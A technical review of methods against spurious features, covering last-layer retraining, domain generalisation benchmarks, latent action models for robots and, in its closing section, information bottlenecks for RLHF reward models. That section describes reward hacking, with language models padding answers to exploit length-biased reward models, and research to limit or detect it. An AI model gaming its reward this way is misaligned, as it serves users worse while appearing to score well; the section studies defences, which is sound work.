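If the encoder already represents the bird, a new head should be enough to classify it correctly. Last-layer retraining tests this by freezing the encoder after ordinary training and fitting a new linear head on other images. Kirichenko and colleagues' version, Deep Feature Reweighting, uses equal numbers of images from every group. They took these images from the validation set, fitted ten heads on different random selections and averaged the weights. They tuned only the strength of a penalty on the head's weights.

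They compared it with group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Task | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | New head | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird or waterbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
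| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

On Waterbirds, the new head lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. This average weights each group by its share of the training set, where the background helps predict the label.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether group DRO improves the encoder or only the head. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After the researchers fitted a new head to each encoder on balanced data, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Across six image and text datasets, none of the special training methods kept an advantage of more than one or two points.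 Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their heads were already close to optimal.

For these methods and datasets, then, special training mainly improved the head. The encoder still represented the background. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted a linear head to predict the background instead of the bird, its worst-group accuracy was about 91%. The representation could support correct outputs on any background, but only with a head that ignored the part encoding the background.

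### The need for balanced data

In 2023 Tyler LaBonte and colleagues reported that a new head helps even when the images used to fit it are as unbalanced as the training set. That would have meant the method took little extra work, because nobody would have to label the backgrounds. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the refitting, and kept the amount of data in each stage constant.

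The new head gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it did worse when they were less balanced. Its score was close to that of a whole network trained on equally balanced data. Hill and colleagues also attribute the earlier successes of methods without group labels to better balance. One such method gives more weight to images that the original network got wrong, which effectively makes the data more balanced.

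A developer therefore still has to know which feature is spurious or have an indirect way to find the minority images. Even balanced data may not remove the problem completely. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious features.

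### Features the encoder never learned

Waterbirds is a weak test of what an encoder learns from biased data, because most of the networks have already learned about birds in pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only a balanced head, without training the encoder on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, and training the encoder on Waterbirds raised it to 92.9%. With ConvNeXt Large, a bigger network whose pretraining images included many of the same bird species, worst-group accuracy was 94% without that training and 94.3% with it. On the other datasets, training on the task did improve the encoders.

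Experiments without pretraining give a better idea of the limits of training a new head. Kirichenko and colleagues used the stacked pictures from Shah and colleagues' study of simplicity bias, which show a digit above each vehicle. When the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of training images, a new head could identify the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, the original network got every mismatched image wrong, and a new head could no longer identify the vehicles with high accuracy. When items of clothing, which are easier to classify, replaced the vehicles, a new head worked well even when the digit always matched.

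In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on Waterbirds from random weights. A balanced head raised worst-group accuracy from 67.4% to 73.3%, a much smaller gain than with the pretrained ResNet-50. Group DRO did little better, at 76.7%. The training set is a likely reason, because its few thousand images may not be enough to learn what distinguishes the birds.

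Chew and Wang identify another obstacle in the averaging step between encoder and head. Many image networks compute a grid of values for each feature and then average over the grid. A value at a single location may depend only on the bird or only on the background, but the average mixes the two. A new head that gives less weight to the average loses information about both.

They measured this with stacked digits and objects by replacing one half of the image at a time and recording how much the output changed:

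share due to the object = change from object / (change from object + change from digit)

The share was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% with a new head. A small attention module then replaced the plain average. The module learns how much weight to give each location, and it was trained together with the head on balanced data. This raised the share to 95.2%, about the same as in a network trained on data where the digit was uninformative.

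On Waterbirds, however, the module raised worst-group accuracy only from 73.3% to 74.6%, so averaging explains little of the shortfall there. It also gave almost no benefit on coloured digits, where the relevant and spurious features occupy the same pixels. On a dataset of animals, training the encoder with spectral decoupling, an auxiliary loss, improved the results of both the plain new head and the attention module, so the gains from a better encoder and a better head can add up.

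### Ordinary training against special objectives

Researchers also compare information penalties and other special objectives on domain generalisation benchmarks, where a network trains on several domains and is tested on a new one. The domains may be photographs, cartoons and sketches, or images from different camera sites. Unlike last-layer retraining, these methods use no data from the test domain.

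Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight special methods on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They also compared three ways to choose the settings, which were using held-out images from the training domains, leaving out one training domain at a time, and using images from the test domain. They do not consider the last a valid benchmark, because a real developer would not have those images.

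Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the special methods. It also beat the best published results on four datasets. On OfficeHome, which contains images of everyday objects in four visual styles, it reached 67.5% accuracy, against 65.5% for the best published result. Part of that advantage came from a larger network, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50 and much of the earlier work used ResNet-18. The comparison with the special methods under identical conditions is therefore stronger evidence.

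Some newer methods do better than this baseline. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports 53.7% on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wild animals photographed at different camera sites, compared with 47.8% for ordinary training. On another dataset, it reports an increase from 77.3% to 80.0%. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average gain of 2.4% across five benchmarks.

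But ordinary training has also improved. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a better-tuned version of ordinary training, beat all recent special methods on Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark. Outside images, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no objective that was significantly better than ordinary training overall, and several that were significantly worse in one of two test settings. The 2020 finding is therefore still a reason to tune the baseline, but it no longer supports the claim that no special method can beat it.

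*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that ordinary training, which pools all the training data, is suboptimal when the relation between input and label differs between domains, and that using information about the domain can then give better predictions.

The gains from a plain information penalty are small and inconsistent. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026) lists 65.6% accuracy with the penalty and 67.1% with ordinary training on OfficeHome, and 50.3% with the penalty and 49.0% with ordinary training on TerraIncognita. Ahuja and colleagues had found a larger gain in their own test with animals at a new camera site.

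### A bottleneck anchored to class names

A plain penalty penalizes every bit equally, whether it describes the object or the background. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, try to make the penalty more selective by giving each class a target. They pass a phrase such as "a photo of a cup" through the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The resulting vector, t_k for class k, stays fixed while the image encoder learns to place images of that class near it.

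The loss has three terms:

loss = L_sem + 0.1 × L_align + L_comp

L_sem is a classification loss that scores each class by the angle between the image's representation and t_k. The other two terms use z̄_k, the mean representation of the images of class k in a training batch:

L_align = −cos(t_k, z̄_k) and L_comp = −‖z̄_k‖

Both are averaged over the classes in the batch. Every representation has length 1, so the mean is long only if the individual vectors point in similar directions. For a cup in front of brick and a cup in front of a white wall, the mean has length 0.71 if their representations are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. L_comp therefore pulls the representations of images in the same class together, whatever their background.

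Lyou and colleagues derive these terms from the conditional entropy bottleneck, using the text vector instead of a learned centre for each class. The method therefore has the same weakness against spurious features as that objective, and it needs backgrounds that vary within each class.

The main comparison is with a linear head on a frozen encoder. In the table, NICO++ is a dataset whose backgrounds change, for example from grass to water. DINOv2 is an encoder trained on unlabeled images.

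| Encoder and test | Linear head | Best earlier method | Text-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, five benchmarks | 64.0% | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| CLIP, five benchmarks | 75.7% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| DINOv2, four benchmarks | 80.1% | 81.3% | 84.9% |
| ResNet-50, NICO++ | 82.5% | 82.6% | 95.7% |
| CLIP, NICO++ | 90.2% | 91.8% | 97.5% |

Large pretrained encoders do not remove the problem by themselves. A linear head on frozen CLIP reached 97.2% on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but only 57.3% on TerraIncognita. The text-anchored method raised the TerraIncognita score to 75.1%.

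Since the linear head leaves the encoder untouched, these gains are not gains over full ordinary training. The ablations, which remove parts of the method, come closer to isolating the effect of the penalty. With ResNet-50, the accuracies were:

| Version | OfficeHome | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_sem only | 73.4% | 92.6% | 35.5% |
| With L_align | 76.0% | 94.2% | 37.3% |
| With L_comp | 78.9% | 95.8% | 57.6% |
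| All three terms | 79.0% | 96.9% | 58.3% |
| All three, random anchors | 76.6% | 95.5% | 36.4% |

Most of the added accuracy comes from pulling each class together. The 23-point gain on DomainNet, which has 345 classes, overstates the benefit, because L_sem alone did worse there than the 41.2% reached by a linear head on the frozen encoder. On OfficeHome and PACS, L_sem alone was already well above the 67.5% and 85.7% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ordinary training. If that rough comparison is fair, the penalty accounts for about half of the total gain on OfficeHome and less than half on PACS.

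Random vectors worked nearly as well as text on these two datasets, but the meaning of the class names mattered a great deal on DomainNet, perhaps because similar classes among its 345 benefit from similar anchors.

Lyou and colleagues chose the weights of the loss terms once, using ResNet-50 and validation images from the training domains of PACS, and kept them for every dataset and encoder. For the competing methods, they followed the usual, less strict practice of choosing settings separately for each test domain. They acknowledge that some encoders may have seen images like the test images during pretraining. They included DINOv2 because they think this is less likely for it, and their method's gain over a linear head was smaller with that encoder, at 4.8 points.

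Removing context can also cause errors. On OfficeHome, the method was wrong on 7.1% of images that another method using CLIP's image encoder got right, although it was right on 13.4% that the other method got wrong. In one case it mistook an oven for a printer, an error that the surroundings might have prevented.

### Recovering weak features that a penalty discards

An information penalty can also lead an encoder to discard parts of the object itself. Suppose a feature takes one bit to represent and reduces the uncertainty about the label by 0.05 bits. At β = 0.1, keeping the feature adds 0.1 to the penalty and lowers the prediction loss by only 0.05, so the best encoder drops it. With β below 0.05, the best encoder would keep it, but when there are few training examples, noise can also seem to reduce the uncertainty slightly, so the encoder may keep the noise too.

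*Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by searching the discarded information a second time. One encoder produces a task code under a strong penalty. Another produces a "noise" code under a weak penalty, and a head predicts the label from both codes, so that the noise code picks up useful information the task code missed. A third network learns to detect whether two codes came from the same input or were paired at random. The encoders learn to prevent this, which pushes the two codes towards statistical independence. A second layer then extracts another task code from the noise code, and the final prediction uses both task codes.

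The image classification experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with very few training images. The table shows the result from the better of two training schedules in each case. The retention method is an earlier attempt to keep features that a bottleneck would discard.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Plain penalty | Retention method | Adversarial separation |
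|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.3% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 28.0% |
| 300 | 32.3% | 34.5% | 35.7% | 36.8% |
| 500 | 37.4% | 39.3% | 42.9% | 41.2% |
| 1,000 | 45.1% | 48.4% | 54.2% | 51.9% |

The method beat ordinary training by about four to seven points, but the retention method was better with 500 images or more. In predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients, the method explained 53% of the variance with 30 training examples, compared with 21% for ordinary training. With 500 examples, ordinary training explained 89% and the method explained 83%.

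In the ablations on concrete and synthetic data, removing the second layer reduced performance the most, which supports the idea that the first layer discards something useful. Removing the adversarial part mainly made results more variable when there was little data. Ning and colleagues used different settings for each dataset. They also used test data to measure sensitivity to the adversarial weight, and recommended a value of at most 0.1, although their main experiments used 1.0 or 1.3.

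They say that the method prevents overfitting to background textures on CIFAR-10, but they did not change the backgrounds between training and testing. There is reason to doubt that it would help with a spurious background, because the second layer recovers whatever still predicts the label in the training data, including a background that usually matches the bird.

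## Evidence from robots, models trained on video, and reward models

A developer who knows that a model relies on image backgrounds can rebalance the data or replace the backgrounds. This is harder for models trained on internet videos, robots in ordinary offices and reward models that grade written answers, because nobody can list all the irrelevant features in advance. Auxiliary objectives would be most useful in these systems, but their effect is hardest to isolate there because researchers usually change the data, the architecture and the objective together.

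### How a latent action model invents actions

Training an inverse model requires a record of the actions, and most videos come without one. A latent action model instead invents a code for whatever changed between two frames. It has two parts, which developers train together:

z_t = h(x_t, x_{t+1}) and x̂_{t+1} = g(x_t, z_t)

loss = ‖x̂_{t+1} − x_{t+1}‖²

The inverse model h receives both frames and outputs the code z, called a latent action. The forward model g receives only the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. Anything that g cannot infer from the first frame has to pass through z. To keep h from copying the second frame into z, developers usually make z small or restrict it to a fixed set of codes.

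If only a robot arm moves, the best use of z is to describe the arm's movement, so z corresponds closely to the real action. Developers can then train a policy to predict z from the current frame, and use a few recordings with true actions to train a decoder that turns z into motor commands. LAPO, which Dominik Schmidt and Minqi Jiang introduced in 2023, uses this method.

When the background moves, z no longer corresponds to the action. Because g must predict the whole picture, describing the motion of leaves in the wind lowers the loss, even though it wouldn't help an ordinary inverse model predict a recorded action. Suppose z can hold only one number, and the arm's movement accounts for 1 unit of squared pixel change while a video behind it accounts for 4. The loss is 4 if z describes the arm and 1 if it describes the video, so the model learns the video's motion as its "action". *Segment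 to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of linear latent action models that also found that z encodes whatever varies most between frames, regardless of the source.

### What a few true actions repair

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured the damage distractors caused on four simulated bodies, including the cheetah and the walker. The distractors were videos playing behind the bodies, camera shake and changes in the bodies' colour. Each task came with 5,000 recordings of an expert. A score of 1 means matching a policy that imitates the expert with every true action available.

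LAPO did badly with these distractors, but several changes improved it. Letting the inverse model compare frames up to ten steps apart halved the error of a linear probe trained to predict the true action. Enlarging z from 128 numbers to 8,192 cut the error by a further factor of 2.5. With two more changes (predicting the next representation instead of the next image, and randomly shifting and rotating the images), the error fell to an eighth of LAPO's.

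Enlarging z is the opposite of an information penalty. The model cannot distinguish the agent's motion from the background's, so a tight limit on z can remove the agent's movement and keep the background's. A z large enough to keep everything also keeps the action, but the policy then has to predict thousands of numbers that mostly describe the background. Its score at best doubled, and it remained only slightly better than a policy that imitated only the few labelled recordings.

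The decoder needs some true action labels anyway. Nikulin and colleagues used the same labels earlier, while the latent action model was still learning, by adding a loss for predicting them from z. With labels on about 2.5% of the data, the average score reached 0.44, and they reported a 4.2-fold gain from this supervision. The methods they compared had the same labels, so the gain came from using the labels to shape the representation.

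With this supervision, a small z was also much less harmful. Reducing it from 8,192 numbers to 64 lowered performance by 16% when training included labels and by 63% when it didn't. Limiting information therefore seems to require a second loss that identifies what to keep.

Label supervision did not remove the background from the encoder's output, though. A separate decoder could still reconstruct the background, just as it could without label supervision. It could not reconstruct the background from the output of an ordinary multi-step inverse model trained on true actions, which did not retain the background videos or the body's colour. This is encouraging for inverse losses, which do not strictly require the encoder to discard anything. However, an inverse model trained only on the labelled recordings predicted actions less accurately on new background videos than the supervised latent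 action model did, probably because the labelled recordings contained fewer backgrounds.

The most discouraging result came from testing the intended use, learning from videos of one body to control another. When the videos showed three of the bodies and the labels came from the fourth, supervision helped, but the policy did no better than one that imitated the labelled recordings alone. The researchers also tuned the latent action models using true actions that a real developer would not have, so the scores are closer to an upper bound than to an estimate of what a developer would achieve.

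### Objects and masks in place of action labels

Internet videos don't come with true motor commands, so two other teams tried to separate the agent from the background in other ways.

In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) split each frame into "slots", vectors that each describe one object or region. They then used a linear probe to select the slots that best predicted the true actions in a small labelled set, and gave the latent action model only those slots. The method still needs a few labels, but only to choose slots.

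With moving backgrounds, the average score on the four simulated bodies rose from 0.13 to 0.24, compared with 0.35 for LAPO trained on clean videos. This recovers half of the drop caused by the distractors, but a policy that scores 0.24 is still poor. The slots came from the pretrained encoder DINOv2, and the researchers suspect that its features explain why slots worked better than masked images when the camera and colours changed too. Some of the gain may therefore come from pretraining rather than from dividing the scene into objects.

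Fechner and colleagues kept the whole image as input and changed which pixels count in the loss:

loss = (1/|M|) × ‖M × (x̂_{t+1} − x_{t+1})‖²

The mask M is 1 on the agent's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and |M| is the number of pixels the agent covers. Errors in the background no longer add to the loss, so describing the background in z brings no benefit. To make the mask, someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM 2.1, a general segmentation model, does the rest.

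They compared this method with the earlier ones on the same bodies and on ten tasks with a robot arm (Meta-World). The percentages are relative to the expert that made the recordings:

| Method | Extra information | Bodies, clean | Bodies, distractors | Arm, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 24% | 8% | 64% |
| Object slots | A few labels to choose slots | 13% | 5% | 83% |
| Mask from SAM 2.1 | A box around the agent | 49% | 36% | 83% |
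| Exact mask | The simulator's own mask | 51% | 38% | 84% |
| LAPO variant supervised with labels | True actions | 61% | 57% | 78% |

Object slots helped with the arm but did worse than plain LAPO on the simulated bodies, where Klepach and colleagues had found that they did better. A competing team ran the new comparison with a different distractor setting, so it casts doubt on the earlier result but does not overturn it.

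The mask recovered much of the lost performance, and it still worked with rough outlines and with up to 75% of the agent hidden. Removing the masked loss more than doubled the probe error, one of the clearer ablation results in the field. But the mask also doubled LAPO's score in clean scenes, so some of its benefit is unrelated to distractors.

Fechner and colleagues' claim that masking closes the gap to the method with true actions holds on the arm but not on the simulated bodies, where masking reaches 36% and the method with true actions reaches 57%. A linear probe recovered the true actions about equally well from both methods' latent actions, so the difference must lie in something the probe does not measure. The researchers suspect that latent actions learned with labels work better when the policy reaches situations that the recordings don't contain.

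### Shortcuts in general robot policies

General robot policies learn from data pooled from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes their reliance on spurious features to too little variety within each sub-dataset and large differences between sub-datasets.

Suppose one laboratory has a brick wall and records only robots picking up cups, and another has a white wall and records only robots opening drawers. The wall then determines the task, so a policy can fit the data without using its instructions. The wall gives one bit of information about the task. If each laboratory spent 10% of its time on the other's task, this would fall to 0.53 bits, and with an even split it would be zero. The wall would still determine the task if the first laboratory recorded ten times as many cups. The same is true if a third laboratory joined with its own wall and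 task, although the pooled dataset would look more diverse.

### Vidar's mask

In *Vidar*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a learned mask on a real two-armed robot. A video generator turns an instruction and the current camera images into a video of the robot doing the task. A second network, an inverse model, then converts the video into movements. Unusually for an inverse model, it needs only one frame at a time, because the "action" is the set of joint and gripper positions visible in that frame.

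The network first computes a mask m from the frame x, rounds each value to 0 or 1, and predicts the action from the pixels that remain:

â = R(round(m) × x)

loss = error in â + λ × (sum of the mask values)

No one marks where the arms are. The mask learns this from the action error, as the learned masks did in simulation, and the penalty removes pixels that the prediction can do without. Feng and colleagues trained it on 20 minutes of demonstrations and counted a prediction as correct if every joint and gripper was within a set tolerance:

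| Penalty strength λ | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 99.9% | 24.3% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 24.4% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 40.7% |
| 0.003 | 99.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 39.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 7.1% |

Training accuracy barely reflects these differences. With the weakest penalty, the masked network does no better than the network without a mask, so the improvement comes from the penalty rather than the added layers. This is unusually direct evidence that an information penalty helps. However, the λ that the researchers used is also the best one in the table, so the 49% may be slightly too high.

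The tests on the real robot were small. The success rates for the individual tasks imply these counts:

| Version | Familiar tasks and backgrounds | New tasks | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15 of 22 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 18 |
| Without the mask | 13 of 22 | 4 of 15 | 4 of 18 |
| Without choosing among videos | 10 of 22 | 5 of 15 | 8 of 18 |
| UniPi, an earlier method | 8 of 22 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 18 |

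The mask made little difference in familiar conditions and a large difference in new ones, as one would expect if it removes irrelevant features. With 18 trials per version, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on new backgrounds about 9% of the time. Across the new tasks and new backgrounds combined, there were 20 successes in 33 trials with the mask and 8 in 33 without it, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

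The comparison with UniPi is much less informative about the mask, because Vidar had two other advantages that UniPi lacked. Vidar pretrained its video generator on about 750,000 robot recordings, and GPT-4o picked the best of three generated videos before the robot moved. In simulation, Vidar learned only from clean scenes, and its success rate fell from 60% to about 15% when the scenes were randomised. The mask is part of the inverse model, so it cannot help if the generator produces a bad video.

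Feng and colleagues also tried an existing segmentation model designed for robots. It often found only one of the two arms or missed the grippers, so methods that rely on ready-made masks may be using incomplete ones.

### DeFI's separate pretraining

*Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that Vidar and similar systems owe most of their success to the video generator and neglect the inverse model. The paper's system, DeFI, pretrains both models on videos of people and robots. The inverse model is a latent action model that uses a fixed set of codes to predict the features of a frame about one second later. The researchers then freeze the video generator and train the rest of the system on robot demonstrations with true actions.

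DeFI succeeded in 81.3% of trials on average across eight tasks on a real robot arm, after training on 1,600 demonstrations. Three other policies trained on the same demonstrations reached between 34% and 48%. Each trial allowed up to 20 attempts, which makes the figures hard to compare with Vidar's. The policies differed in architecture and pretraining data. The trials varied the objects' positions but not their surroundings. The result is therefore good evidence that the whole system works, but weak evidence that the inverse objective makes it robust.

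The ablations come from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot trains in three environments and is tested in a fourth, where it receives five instructions in a row. The full system completed 4.51 instructions on average. This fell to 4.16 without pretraining for the inverse model and to 3.28 without pretraining for the forward model, so forward pretraining mattered more.

Replacing the fixed set of codes with a continuous latent action lowered the score to 4.20, although Nikulin and colleagues had advised against fixed codes for real-world video. The two results may be compatible, because DeFI's inverse model predicts features instead of pixels and keeps learning from true actions during fine-tuning, which could correct a code that describes the wrong motion.

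DeFI also gives a rough idea of how much the variety of the data contributes. Leaving videos of people out of the forward model's pretraining lowered the score by 0.32, to 4.19, nearly as much as skipping the inverse pretraining. Leaving them out of the inverse model's pretraining lowered it by 0.17, to 4.34. The paper reports 3.92 for leaving them out of both, but the success rates printed beside that figure add up to 4.34. Neither Vidar's nor DeFI's real-robot comparison includes a policy trained with replaced backgrounds, so they don't show whether that simpler remedy would have worked as well.

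Freezing the forward model hurt performance on another simulated benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report that the model had learned from real images and kept predicting real-looking images in the simulator, which misled the inverse model. DeFI opened and closed drawers successfully in 38.6% of trials there, compared with 57.0% for an older policy.

### Reward models that score length or style

A reward model gives a score to a language model's answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers from which a person has chosen the better one, using the loss

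−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

If people tended to choose longer answers, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to score length itself. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers, which is a form of reward hacking. Here the distribution shift is caused by training the language model, which favors answers that the reward model overrates, whereas a robot encounters a repainted wall by chance.

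Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, add a variational bottleneck to the reward model, so the loss becomes

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + β × (KL for the chosen answer + KL for the rejected answer)

Each KL term compares the noisy representation of one answer with a standard Gaussian. The stated aim is to remove only the information that remains once the human preference is known. But the Gaussian is the same for all answers, so in practice the terms also penalize information that predicts the preference.

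Whether this removes length depends on how well length predicts people's choices. As a simplified example, suppose it takes one bit to record which of two answers is longer and one bit to record which is more accurate, and the two are independent. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the more accurate one 75% of the time, length provides about 0.03 bits of information about the choice and accuracy about 0.19. Any β between these values removes length and keeps accuracy. If the percentages were swapped, the same β would remove accuracy and keep length.

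Chen and colleagues argue that compression itself favours a shortcut once the shortcut predicts the reward. They propose a reward model that checks every step of an answer. A shortcut that yields the right conclusion should fail the checks on the steps before it. This assumes that a shortcut cannot produce convincing steps. Chen and colleagues concede that the checker may also use shortcuts, but argue that the method still works as long as these differ from the language model's.

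### How well InfoRM works

In the clearest test of InfoRM, Miao and colleagues replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, so that the true objective was known. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, in one version with 25% of the labels deliberately reversed. When a language model was trained with a standard reward model, its score from that model kept rising while its gold score began to fall. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising.

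This shows that the bottleneck can limit reward hacking, but not that it removes a bias towards length. Length is a spurious feature, not random noise like the reversed labels. If the gold model itself gives long answers higher scores, a reward model that does the same counts as accurate.

GPT-4 judged the answers from models trained on real human choices. On questions about helpfulness, InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons with a standard reward model and lost 12.0%. Against an average of several reward models (WARM), it won 41.1% and lost 25.5%, but InfoRM and WARM were about equal on a set of more general instructions. Miao and colleagues note that the win rates depend on the wording of GPT-4's instructions, and such a judge may also favor certain lengths or styles.

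Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, repeated the comparison with four language models. The most demanding opponent was often a standard reward model combined with a penalty for moving far from the original language model, which is common practice. The table shows how often InfoRM, without such a penalty, won and lost against it:

| Language model | Helpfulness: won | Helpfulness: lost | Harmlessness: won | Harmlessness: lost |
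|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4% | 9.9% | 34.9% | 28.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% | 9.1% | 37.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 14.7% | 29.7% | 37.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1% | 12.1% | 25.1% | 27.3% |

InfoRM leads by a wide margin on helpfulness. On harmlessness, it leads narrowly with two models and loses with the other two, so the bottleneck is not a general substitute for restraining the language model directly.

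In the 2025 paper, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from ordinary answers in InfoRM's representation, but not in a standard reward model's. The paper's new method subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to this distance, measured relative to the normal spread of the representations. With this penalty, InfoRM beat the same opponent on harmlessness with Qwen2.5-7B too, winning 33.9% and losing 27.1%. The bottleneck serves partly to detect reward hacking here, which may be as valuable as its effect on the reward. All these comparisons come from InfoRM's developers, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

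Information penalties are attractive partly because nobody has to name the bias in advance. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also takes an information-theoretic approach. Correcting a single known bias is riskier because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues, it redirects optimisation pressure. For example, a language model that is no longer rewarded for length might use more headings and bullet points instead.

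A direct test has to set such cues against quality, as the hard questions in the RM-Bench benchmark do. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model that builds its score from a few non-negative factors, which is a different way of limiting what it uses. Its scores correlated less with length than those of the corresponding standard models. On the hard questions, its two versions improved accuracy by 2.7 and 2.0 percentage points, but they were still right only 60.4% and 59.2% of the time.
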